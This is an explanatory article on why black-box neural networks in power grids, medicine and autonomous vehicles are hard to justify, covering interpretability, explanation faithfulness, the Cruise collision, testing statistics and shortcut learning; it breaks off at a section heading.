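# Black-box AI in safety-critical systems: why its outputs are hard to justify, and the methods for explaining and assuring them

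## What makes a model a black box, and what an explanation is

A black-box model is one whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose workings they cannot follow, even with full access to its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Grid companies use such models to forecast demand and screen the network for instability. Hospitals use them to read scans and flag patients who are getting worse, and vehicle makers use them to detect pedestrians and choose a path. These systems are safety-critical, meaning that their failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property, the environment or an essential service. Engineers in such fields have long had to show that their equipment is safe enough to use. With ordinary software, they can point to the rule the program follows and check that it is right. They cannot do this with a black-box model,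 and the field of explainable AI (XAI) grew up around attempts to supply a substitute for that rule.

### How a neural network computes an output

Most of these models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common function changes negative sums to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The results become the inputs of the next layer, and the last layer gives the output.

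Take a made-up network that estimates the risk that a hospital patient will deteriorate. It has two inputs, breathing rate *r* and oxygen shortfall *s*, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, r + s − 1)

h₂ = max(0, r − s)

The last layer computes a score z = 3h₁ + h₂ − 1 and converts it to a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). For a patient with r = 0.8 and s = 0.6, h₁ is 0.4 and h₂ is 0.2, so z is 0.4 and the estimated risk is about 60%.

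This network has only nine parameters, but it contains a fault that is easy to miss. Suppose a patient's breathing rate stays at 0.6 while the oxygen shortfall grows from 0.2 to 0.4. The first neuron's output stays at zero, the second's shrinks, and the estimated risk falls from 35% to 31% even though the patient has got worse. A reviewer can find this fault by working through the calculation by hand, and can then send the model back.

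Real networks have far too many parameters to work through by hand. A training procedure, not a person, sets their weights by comparing the network's outputs with known answers, adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this over many examples. According to *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, published by the AI company Anthropic in 2023, researchers know the mathematics of a trained network exactly, since each neuron does simple arithmetic, but they do not know why that arithmetic produces the behaviour they see. That makes it hard to certify a model as safe.

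Besides its size, a network is hard to explain because the effect of each input depends on which neurons are active. In the toy network, a small rise in breathing rate increases the first patient's score by four times the rise. For a patient with r = 0.3 and s = 0.5, both neurons are at zero, and the same rise doesn't change the score. Two neurons allow at most four patterns of activity. Three hundred allow up to 2³⁰⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of those patterns never occur, but the rest are still too many to check one by one.

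Specialists with complete access to a model have tried to do better than inspection, mostly on language models, the large networks that generate text. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) recounts how they first looked for one neuron per concept, then for concepts spread over combinations of neurons. They then found that different teams had produced conflicting maps of the same model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) describes one obstacle to this work. A single neuron can contribute to several parts of the computation, in ways that vary with context, so its weights are hard to read directly.

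Neural networks may be less opaque than that suggests. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged this an important advance, but said it does not show that interpretability will soon be solved. Labelling every neuron in a model would still describe its parts more than explain why a particular patient got a particular score. In December 2026 Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding networks' mechanisms and towards nearer-term safety work.

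### Secrecy, expertise and scale

People call a model opaque for different reasons, and the remedies differ. A hospital that buys a risk score may not know its formula because the vendor treats it as a trade secret, even though the formula might be short and the vendor might understand it fully. A contract or a law can require the vendor to disclose it. If the vendor publishes the formula but the ward staff lack the training to read it, teaching them or translating it into plainer terms will help. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, a guest essay on the OECD's AI site, notes that what a data scientist finds clear may confuse a judge or a regulator.

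The opacity that remains after full disclosure to the best specialists available comes from the scale and form of the learned function. Only this opacity makes a model a black box in the sense defined above. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, add that a learned model's structure may not match the features a human would use, so interpretation would stay difficult even for someone who could inspect the whole model.

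The same hospital can easily face all of these at once, so it matters which one a remedy addresses. If a vendor responds to a demand for transparency by handing over a file of several million weights, the model is no longer secret, but the clinicians understand it hardly any better than before.

### Explanations and interpretable models

One response is to use an interpretable model instead of a black box, one simple or structured enough that a person can follow its calculation. The standard examples are linear regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and short decision trees. The other response is to keep the black box and add a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of an output that a separate method produces from the finished model.

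Post-hoc explanations take several forms. A feature attribution assigns each input a numerical share of the output. Some methods calculate these shares using Shapley values, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. Suppose the toy network sets off an alarm whenever the risk exceeds 50%. For the patient at 60%, the smallest change to any one input that would have prevented the alarm is a drop in breathing rate from 0.8 to 0.7.

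Both of those are local explanations, which concern one output, whereas a global explanation concerns the whole model. With linear regression there is hardly a difference, because the same weights apply to every patient. With a network the two differ, as in the toy example, where breathing rate mattered a great deal for one patient and not at all for another. Even a perfect local explanation therefore gives little assurance about the next patient. A global explanation has to average or simplify, so it may leave out the rare case that injures somebody.

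### Faithfulness and plausibility

The faithfulness of an explanation is how closely it matches what actually determined the model's output, and its plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. Neither guarantees the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticized researchers for confusing them. An explanation can be faithful even when the output is wrong, and engineers can use such an explanation to see where the error came from.

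Their illustration is a fictional system that classifies text and displays a heat map, which highlights the words that supposedly counted most. In fact, the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system classified the text. It falls on random content words when the output is correct and on random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find highlighted content words more convincing, so they tend to accept the correct outputs and doubt the wrong ones, and their decisions improve. But the heat map would not help an engineer find faults in the classifier.

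The case is extreme, but developers can easily produce plausible but unfaithful explanations by accident. If they train a text generator on explanations that people wrote, it will learn to write similar ones, but nothing in that training ties them to the model's calculation. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when someone relies on it, as when a judge reads an explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

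Expertise helps a reader judge whether an explanation's reasoning is sound, but whether the model used that reasoning is a separate question. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Plausible to Actionable* that technical vocabulary may convince a lay reader of a diagnosis while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning behind it. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human judgement cannot establish whether the stated reasons were the model's own, because anyone who could tell by looking would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

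Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, for instance by deleting the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and seeing whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions, and calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Plausible explanations and robust models do not guarantee faithfulness. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) trained models to rely on the intended evidence instead of misleading shortcuts. Some of this training made the explanations more plausible, but it raised their measured fidelity to the model less consistently. One method made the models more robust to shortcuts but lowered the fidelity score. An explanation can also be faithful to a model that relies on the wrong evidence.

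An explanation can be useful without being perfectly faithful to the model. Every explanation simplifies, so it loses information, and a determined critic will always find inputs where it departs from the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, since a method might be faithful enough for some tasks or kinds of input but not others. They leave open how to measure this. This framing matters for safety engineers, who judge a brake by whether it is good enough for a particular vehicle on particular roads.

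### What it means to justify an output

In safety engineering, justifying an output means showing that acting on it is acceptably safe. Engineers often have to justify a policy of acting on such outputs, because nobody can review each detection of a pedestrian before the brakes respond. McDermid and colleagues describe assurance as justified confidence in a system. For conventional critical software, engineers define safety requirements, refine them at each stage of development and verify that the finished program meets them. Developers of a learned model instead train it, measure its performance and adjust it until the performance is satisfactory. In 2021, McDermid and colleagues found that existing standards gave no basis for assuring that process.

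Engineers can use an explanation as one kind of evidence, alongside others, in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. McDermid and colleagues give an example from intensive care, where doctors must decide when to wean a patient off a ventilator. They compared two neural networks of different design that predict readiness for weaning in the next hour, trained on 1,839 patient admissions and tested on 231 others. The networks were 86.5% and 87.1% accurate and performed similarly on other measures, but a feature-attribution method showed that they relied on different inputs. The slightly less accurate network gave more weight to depth of breathing and ventilator settings, which clinicians would normally consider, and almost none to age, gender or ethnicity. The other gave noticeable weight to age and gender.

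The comparison gives a regulator useful information that the accuracy figures do not. But McDermid and colleagues warn against inferring from it that the first network is less biased, since a model can disadvantage a group without using the group's label. The comparison also assumes that the attributions are faithful. Their agreement with clinical knowledge makes them plausible but does not show that they are faithful.

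Explaining a model's output does not justify it. An attribution can show which inputs carried weight, but it cannot show whether the model should rely on them. A feature gets its weight in training because it helps to predict the training data. Whether age should influence who comes off a ventilator is a question for the people who chose the data and approved the model. A vehicle developer who accepts more false alarms in order to miss fewer pedestrians is also making a decision, and McDermid and colleagues insist that people have to answer for it.

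### Who asks for an explanation, and why

Different people want explanations for different purposes. McDermid and colleagues distinguish six: clarity, compliance with rules, confidence in a prediction, consent and control, the ability to challenge a decision, and continual improvement. The table adapts their analysis to five audiences.

| Who asks | Main purposes | When | Local or global |
|---|---|---|---|
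| Developer or service provider | Confidence, compliance, improvement | Before deployment | Global |
| Regulator | Confidence, compliance | Before deployment | Global |
| Operator, such as a clinician or remote pilot | Confidence, control, challenge | With the output | Both |
| Affected person, such as a patient | Challenge | With the output or afterwards | Local |
| Accident investigator | Clarity, compliance, improvement | After the incident | Both |

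McDermid and colleagues based this scheme on their experience with developers, industry and regulators, and they call for empirical studies to confirm it. Still, it shows why a single explanation will rarely suit everyone. A regulator deciding whether to approve an automated vehicle needs to know about the data as well as the model, for example whether the training set covers every sort of road junction in the country. A heat map for one junction doesn't help much with that, but an investigator may need exactly that heat map and has weeks to study it.

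Operators have the least time to wait for an explanation. The attributions in the ventilator example took one or two minutes to compute on a modest computer, which is acceptable for a prediction about the next hour but far too slow in a moving car. McDermid and colleagues also doubt that drivers would find explanations useful while driving. They suggest that using a more powerful model in cars might be justifiable, provided that investigators can still apply explanation methods after an incident.

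The person affected by a model's output may never use the system. If a model ranks a patient as low priority, the patient can use a local explanation to find a mistake, such as a wrong reading in the record. If the record is accurate but the patient objects that the ranking is unfair, the hospital will have to give its own reasons for using the model.

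## What has to be justified in power grids, medicine and autonomous vehicles

A grid operator, a doctor and a driverless-car developer may all depend on a neural network, but they have very different amounts of time to question its output. They also differ in whether anything outside the model can reveal an error before somebody gets hurt.

### Power grids

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electricity demand. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two learned forecasting tools that its staff already use. One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries will hold, and the other predicts the demand of large customers that can cut their consumption at short notice. Both forecast up to a week ahead and update every hour. ERCOT averages the forecasts of seven models and adds a neural network for some extreme weather.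 Several of the seven models contain many decision trees, so a person cannot follow how the average was reached as they could with a single short tree.

Forecasts are fairly easy to judge, because ERCOT can check them against the true value within hours or days. Errors in market prices can stay hidden for longer. ERCOT has relied on hand-written rules to find them, and some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. In August 2025 it was developing a machine-learning detector to find such anomalies and trace them to faulty input data. Other grid companies have considered a wider range of uses. CIGRE, the international association of power engineers, surveyed 109 people in 26 countries in 2022 and 2023. Its *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* then examined several uses in detail, including sorting control-room alarms and assessing whether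 the grid would remain stable after a fault.

Operators also have to know whether the grid would survive a contingency, such as the loss of a line or generator. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator, which covers 15 US states and Manitoba, checks about 10,000 contingencies every few minutes, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality*. An exact check solves the alternating-current equations by repeatedly correcting an estimate until it fits. This takes too long to do for every contingency, so operators often use a simpler method, the DC approximation, which leaves out voltage levels. *PhyPro-FM* (2026) describes how engineers have turned to neural networks for this screening because a trained network can produce an answer in one pass.

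The most ambitious of these networks are grid foundation models, which developers train on many grids and operating conditions so that utilities can adapt them to several tasks. They feature prominently in the Genesis Mission, a US government programme for AI in science that announced 278 projects in July 2026. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory said at the launch that operators analyse only a handful of the billions of plausible scenarios, the trade magazine POWER reported. He said the models could cut studies for connecting data centres from months or years to minutes. The Department of Energy has since chosen Brookhaven to lead a three-year, $14.2 million project. Its goal, according to the laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid*, is a model that can simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours.

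Most of this work is still research, and nearly all the July awards fund early-stage tests of whether an approach is worth pursuing. With one award, Siemens Energy is building a system that ranks ways of switching grid equipment to relieve congestion. Operators will review each recommendation before anyone acts on it. Another model, GENCO, is further along. Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues (2026) report in *GENCO* that it calculates power flows up to 30 times faster than a standard exact solver. They also tested it on operating data from the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec, but they do not present it as a replacement for the tools that control rooms use in real time.

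#### What operators and regulators ask for

The engineers who install such a model have to justify it first to the operators who will act on its output, and may later have to justify it to a regulator or to a power company that disputes a price. *The Essential Role for Explainable AI (XAI) in AI/ML* (Tirupati and Fu, 2025) lists ERCOT's requirements for its applications, including that people can interpret them and trace their results. The reasons the paper gives include legal disputes, regulatory compliance and a reliable power supply.

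ERCOT says that it has been slow to adopt machine learning partly because the models are hard to interpret, and that power engineers hesitate to trust recommendations they cannot follow. It considers explainable AI key to changing this. Tirupati and Fu suggest, for example, using explanations to show whether weather, time of day or prices drive a forecast of large customers' demand. An operator who knows that the price feed is faulty could then discount a forecast that depends heavily on prices. But this is what ERCOT expects from these methods, and an explanation would help in this way only if it were faithful to the model.

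The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the grid in the United States and much of Canada. In a November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations, NERC asks that operators be able to question a result, that the system warn them when conditions fall outside the range of its training data, and that a human make the final decision.

NERC compares the ability to question an AI's result with the ability to question a state estimator, the program control rooms already use to work out the condition of the whole grid from many imperfect measurements. If the estimator's answer looks wrong, engineers can examine the residuals, which are the gaps between the measurements and the values the estimate implies. A large residual may lead them to a broken meter. This is a demanding standard for explainable AI, because residuals test the program's answer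 against evidence from outside the program, whereas a feature attribution describes only how the model used its inputs.

Operators also need time to question a result. They may have hours to consider a forecast and minutes for a contingency. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026) reports that NERC has also seen large customers' demand drop or oscillate within seconds, which leaves operators little or no time to respond. In those cases, a human can have final authority only by deciding beforehand what the automatic equipment may do.

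#### The check that physics provides

Known physical laws restrict what a correct answer to a grid calculation can look like, an advantage that medicine and driving lack. *Graph Machine Learning* (2026) calls these laws hard constraints on any valid solution. Suppose a model predicts that 100 megawatts flow into a substation on one line while 60 and 30 flow out on two others, and the substation serves no customers of its own. The prediction leaves 10 megawatts unaccounted for, so an engineer can tell that it is wrong without knowing the true flows or how the model works.

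GENCO's developers recommend using such power-balance errors, together with breaches of equipment limits, to pick out suspect cases and then running a conventional solver on them. But wrong predictions can still balance, as they would if the model had predicted 70 and 30 megawatts when the true flows were 50 and 50. Catching that error requires the electrical properties of each line, and the company's records of those may be wrong. This kind of check doesn't work for demand forecasts, because no physical law determines how much electricity people will use tomorrow.

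*Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow* (Jolotia and Pareek, 2026) shows how a check can miss a serious error. Jolotia and Pareek tested three foundation models under distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use. For one of them, LUMINA, which sets the output of each generator, they lengthened twelve lines on a test grid with 118 connection points. LUMINA does not account for line resistance, so it gave the same answer at every length while the correct answer changed. It was five times as accurate as the DC approximation at the original length, but its error was 1.8 times that of DC when the lines were six times as long. The power imbalance in its answer, which an operator could calculate without knowing the true solution, stayed at 136 megawatts at every length.

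Which quantity the engineers check also matters. Jolotia and Pareek added a heavily loaded short line to a 2,000-point grid and ran GridSFM, a foundation model from Microsoft. Its estimate of generating cost stayed within about 1% of the correct figure, but its settings pushed nearby generators far past their limits for reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that supports voltage. The average excess rose from 23% to 482% of the generators' permitted range.

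A conventional solver fails visibly when it cannot find a solution, but GridSFM returned answers even when demand was 10% above the highest level at which a solution existed. When Jolotia and Pareek fed those answers into a conventional power-flow calculation, it failed to converge for only 40% of them, so an engineer would also have had to check the generators' limits. NERC's request for a warning outside the training range therefore matters even on a grid, where much else can be checked.

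### Medicine

Hospitals use AI to read scans, flag deteriorating patients and interpret heart traces, and doctors ask language models for advice on diagnosis and treatment. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 emergency and intensive-care staff at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and found that 22 had already used AI in their clinical work. Respondents most often wanted help with choosing antibiotics and interpreting images.

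The clinician usually has to justify a decision made with an AI tool to the patient and colleagues, and perhaps later to a court. The vendor and the hospital have to justify using the tool at all. A radiologist may have several minutes to review a scan, or much longer if it is not urgent, but a doctor treating a patient in shock may have almost no time.

In medicine, it is often hard to find out whether a model was right. A biopsy can confirm a suspected tumour within days, but if the model misses a tumour, the error may go unnoticed until the patient develops symptoms. Alerts that a patient is deteriorating are even harder to judge, because if staff respond and the patient recovers, the treatment may have worked or the alarm may have been false.

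It may be impossible to ever know whether a treatment recommendation was right for a particular patient. In a trial that Emory researchers are running, an algorithm identifies patients with infections who may be more likely to survive on one intravenous fluid than on another, and an alert prompts the doctor to change the order. Each patient gets only one course of treatment, so nobody can observe what the alternative would have done for that person. A trial can show whether the advice helps on average, but it can't confirm an individual recommendation, whereas a power balance check can show that a particular flow in a grid is impossible.

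Before any harm occurs, the main check on the model's answer is the clinician's judgement, sometimes with a further test or a second opinion. This check isn't fully independent if the clinician has already seen the answer. In the Emory survey, 79% of respondents agreed that over-reliance on AI (accepting its output when it is wrong) puts patients at risk.

#### What clinicians say they want

Clinicians disagree about whether they need explanations. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 23 British clinicians about software that interprets electrocardiograms, which are traces of the heart's electrical activity. Most did not mind whether they understood how an algorithm reached its conclusion, as long as it was highly accurate. Some pointed out that emergencies leave no time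 to reason about a computer's output. One emergency doctor said, "I actually want to know less, because we are overwhelmed with so many things." Another compared experienced doctors' reading of a trace to a black box, because it relies partly on instinct.

A minority did want explanations, to learn an algorithm's weaknesses or to reassure patients that their doctors understood the machines. Almost nobody was describing software they already used. Most distrusted their current software, and several had learned early in their careers to ignore it. One junior doctor recalled being terrified when a monitor signalled a heart attack that the doctor could not find anywhere on the trace.

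At Emory, by contrast, all 57 respondents rated transparency as important or very important, and 79% said understanding how AI produces its output increases their trust. Three quarters would trust AI for a stable patient on a ward, but only 44% would for a critically ill patient in intensive care. Darla and colleagues also interviewed 11 staff and repeatedly heard that clinicians must be able to override an AI recommendation, which is close to what NERC wants for grid operators.

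The two groups may disagree less than these results suggest. The British clinicians were willing to give up explanations in return for high accuracy, but a hospital would first have to establish that accuracy. Respondents to the Emory survey said how important transparency was without having to give up anything for it. The studies also dealt with different kinds of explanation. Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues defined explainability as being able to understand every step an algorithm takes to produce its output. When Darla and colleagues showed their interviewees mock alerts, seven of the 11 preferred a fuller rationale with a link to the clinical study behind it. A doctor could learn from that link why the treatment might work, but not why the model had selected this patient. The British interviewees liked coloured highlights that showed which part of a trace the software had used.

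Both studies used small samples of volunteers, and several of the Emory researchers also work on the fluid trial. Neither study measured whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions, though other researchers have tested this in experiments. But the interviews suggest that a hospital should ask its staff what kind of explanation they have in mind before it buys a system that provides one. For an emergency team, a highlighted section of a heart trace may be more useful than a full account of the algorithm, because a doctor can look at that section and disagree with the algorithm.

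### Autonomous vehicles

Companies such as Waymo in the United States and Baidu in China carry passengers in cars with no driver. Many ordinary cars also use learned models to steer or brake while a human supervises. The models detect nearby objects, predict how they will move, and help choose a path and speed.

At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 70 metres in the five seconds a person would need to read a twenty-word explanation of why it was not braking. Explanations are therefore useful before release, to developers and approval authorities, and after a crash, to investigators, who can spend months studying a single second of driving.

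Apart from any supervising driver, the checks that operate before a crash are automatic. A laser sensor may detect an obstacle that the camera system has missed, and a separate emergency system may apply the brakes. The car can also use physics to calculate whether it will stop before reaching an object it has detected, but not to discover that it has missed a pedestrian.

#### Why a Cruise car moved after a collision

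On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped. It then drove forward about six metres with her trapped underneath, reaching more than 12 kilometres an hour. Video showed the car's movements but did not show why it drove forward after stopping.

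The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the events from the car's records for a law firm that Cruise had hired, and Cruise published the findings in January 2024. Exponent found that the software had got the pedestrian's position wrong and classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull out of traffic instead of staying where it was. A side camera captured the woman's feet and lower legs, and the software briefly detected the legs, but it neither identified them as part of a person nor tracked them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

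The explanation was specific enough for Cruise to act on. In November 2023 the company recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed how they respond after a collision. But correcting how the software classified this crash would not have settled whether a car should pull over after a side impact. People had chosen that response, presumably because a stationary car can block traffic or cause another crash, and they had to justify it for cases in which the software misjudged what the car had hit.

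Investigators also depended on Cruise for evidence. The company's early reports to federal safety regulators left out the dragging, and it later paid a penalty for the omission. Regulators need to know what happened before an explanation of the system's behavior, however faithful, can help them.

Exponent could trace the error because the car's software had separate stages, with records of what each had detected and decided. Some developers now train a single network to turn camera images directly into a planned path. Unless the network also produces intermediate outputs, investigators will have fewer such records and will have to rely more on post-hoc explanations. They would need to show that these explanations are faithful to how the network reached its output.

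The table compares the three domains.

| Domain | Time available | Who receives the justification | Independent check before harm | Typical harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grids | Hours or days for forecasts, minutes for contingencies, seconds in some disturbances | Operators, regulators, market participants | Power balance, equipment limits and conventional solvers, but not for demand forecasts | Blackouts, damaged equipment |
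| Medicine | Seconds or minutes in emergencies, hours or days otherwise | Clinicians, patients, regulators | Clinician's judgement, further tests, second opinion | Missed diagnosis, wrong or delayed treatment |
| Autonomous vehicles | Fractions of a second while driving, months for approval or investigation | Developers, approval authorities, investigators | Other sensors, separate emergency braking, a supervising driver in some cars | Death or injury in a collision |

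## How far test results can justify an opaque model

The simplest way to justify relying on a black-box model is to test it on many cases and count the errors, which does not require understanding the model. But engineers have less other evidence for a learned model than for ordinary software, so they rely more on tests, and the rarer a failure is, the more testing it takes to rule it out.

### Requirements and examples

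Engineers build conventional safety-critical software from written requirements, and record which code implements each one and which test checks it. A patient monitor, for example, might have to sound an alarm within ten seconds of oxygen saturation falling below 90%. A reviewer can find the lines that compare the reading with 90 and start the timer, and will notice if a requirement has no code.

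A learned model breaks this trace from requirement to code. Nobody can define in pixels what every pedestrian looks like, so developers collect images, label the pedestrians and train a network to reproduce the labels. The labelled examples are, in effect, the specification. If they include nobody in a wheelchair, a reviewer can't discover the gap by reading the code. Developers can still write a requirement to detect wheelchair users, but they can't point to the weights that fulfil it. They can only test the network on pictures of wheelchair users, if someone thinks to do so.

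*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) discusses the safety engineer Philip Koopman's remark that machine learning "breaks the Vee". The Vee is a standard diagram of development, with requirements and design running down one side and the matching tests up the other. Rigorous development gives engineers good reason to expect a system to be safe before they test it, and the tests then confirm or refute that expectation. Without that rigor, most of the confidence has to come from the tests.

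Nolte and colleagues think machine learning gets too much of the blame for gaps in requirements, because a car that ran entirely on hand-written rules would also meet situations its developers had not foreseen. That is true of driving, but less so of a patient monitor with a narrow task. Hand-written rules also let a reviewer who thinks of a new situation work out what the car would do.

### How much testing a rare failure needs

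Suppose a system has the same unknown probability *p* of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

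p ≈ 3/n

If none of 3,000 patients in a drug trial suffers liver failure, the trial shows with 95% confidence that the risk is below about one in 1,000.

The testing time becomes impractical for the most critical systems, such as flight controls, where engineers may aim for no more than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Showing this by testing would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years for one machine and 34 years for 10,000 machines running at once. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered an even stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. If a system just met that target, 10,000 copies would run for an average of 114 years before the first one failed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) addressed the same problem in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability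 for Software-Based Systems*.

Butler and Finelli also asked whether engineers could reach the target by fixing bugs as they found them and projecting the improvement forward. They extrapolated from data on six programs in an earlier experiment. One program would have needed 23 fixes, and finding the last of those bugs would have taken about 340,000 years of running time.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied similar statistics to autonomous vehicles. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would need about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the fleet would need about 435 million miles.

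Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much more driving. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's figures for a 95% confidence level. The second row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures in testing | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
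| Rate lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

### When the arithmetic stops applying

The 3/n bound holds only for independent trials, and even a large number of tests may include few independent ones. Suppose engineers at the Midcontinent grid operator compared a neural network with an exact solver on all their roughly 10,000 contingencies every five minutes. They would make nearly 2.9 million comparisons in a day. If the two always agreed, the formula would put the network's error rate below about one in a million. But the grid changes little in five minutes, so most of the comparisons would nearly repeat earlier ones. Tests on a mild April day would also give no evidence about an ice storm, when the network may well be weakest. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, note that training data often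 contain too few extreme events, and that models tend to fit common conditions closely while missing rare ones.

The failure rate also depends on where people use the model. Suppose a pedestrian detector fails once in 100,000 encounters in clear weather and once in 100 in fog. A developer who tests it in a city without fog will measure the first rate. In a city where 5% of encounters happen in fog, the same detector will fail about 50 times as often. More testing in the first city would make the estimate more precise but would not reveal the higher failure rate in fog.

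Test results are also hard to carry over from one version of a model to the next. When programmers change one module of a conventional program, they can often show that the others still work as before and reuse the earlier evidence for them. Retraining a network can change any of its weights and therefore any of its outputs, so the old version's record doesn't strictly apply to the new one. Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars would cover about 1.8 million miles in a month. If the developer released a new version every month, a month without a death would show only that that month's version had a death rate less than about 150 times the human rate.

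### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A model can also pass its tests through shortcut learning, which means relying on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with it. If the test data come from the same source, the feature will predict the right answer there too, so the test can't expose the problem.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied networks trained on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images carried a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% of the NIH images, so a network could do well by identifying the hospital an image came from. Networks trained to identify the hospital were right more than 99.9% of the time, and heat maps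 suggested that they relied partly on the metal markers that staff place on patients to distinguish left from right.

Each pneumonia network's score is how often it ranked a random image with pneumonia above a random one without it. A network trained on data from both hospitals scored 93% on new images from those hospitals but 82% on images from a third, at Indiana University. Ranking the images from the first two hospitals only by which hospital they came from would have scored 86%.

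A further experiment linked the problem to the difference in pneumonia rates. Zech and colleagues selected training images so that pneumonia was either equally common at both hospitals or ten times as common at one of them. The tenfold difference improved the networks' scores at the original hospitals but not in Indiana. Performance was significantly worse at a new hospital in only three of the team's five comparisons.

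DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found similar shortcuts in networks meant to detect COVID-19 (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2021). The networks relied partly on text markers and other features outside the lungs, and did much worse on images from new hospitals.

In both studies, testing revealed the fault once the researchers used images from elsewhere. A hospital can likewise protect itself by testing a model on its own patients before relying on it. But it would have to repeat the test after replacing its scanners or changing how staff mark the images, which requires someone to realize that such a change might matter.

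### The case for relying on validated performance

The philosopher Alex London argues that accuracy matters more than explainability in medicine. He points out that doctors often have to act without understanding the underlying causes. Theories about how a treatment works are frequently uncertain, and rigorous trials are often a better guide, so it would be odd to hold software to a standard that medicine itself doesn't meet. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on this question and found that London's work had become the main reference point for his side of the debate.

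Others in the debate add that doctors prescribe paracetamol, metformin and many antidepressants although researchers do not fully know how they work. Nobody can fully explain a neural network either, so these drugs are a closer comparison than MRI scanners. Most doctors who order an MRI scan could not explain how the machine forms an image, but its manufacturer could.

London also stresses that insisting on explanations can lead to deaths. Suppose an opaque model misses 5% of cancers and the best interpretable one misses 8%. A hospital that chooses the interpretable model will miss 30 more cancers among every 1,000 patients who have the disease, and it will find that choice hard to justify to those 30 people.

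Critics reply that drug trial results carry over to new settings better than a model's do. They cite a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Blackman and Veerapen answer that this is a problem with the model and its training data, and that an explanation would not necessarily solve it. A clinician can check whether patients of a certain age or ethnicity were well represented in the training data without knowing how the model works. This is a good answer for characteristics that somebody thought to record, but it helps less with something like a metal marker, which nobody would have listed as relevant.

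Another objection is that an accurate model may not improve patients' health, because doctors may ignore its advice or trust it too much. That is a reason to run trials of doctors using the model, not just measure the model alone, but it does not undermine London's main argument. Blackman and Veerapen find the case against letting black boxes act autonomously compelling, but they do not think it extends to tools that advise a clinician who makes the decision.

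How often the errors occur also matters. If a model misses about 5% of tumours, a test on 1,000 confirmed cases will measure that rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. London's argument is strong here if the test patients resemble the ones the hospital treats. It is much harder to apply to failures that might happen once in 100 million miles.

### What the robotaxi record shows

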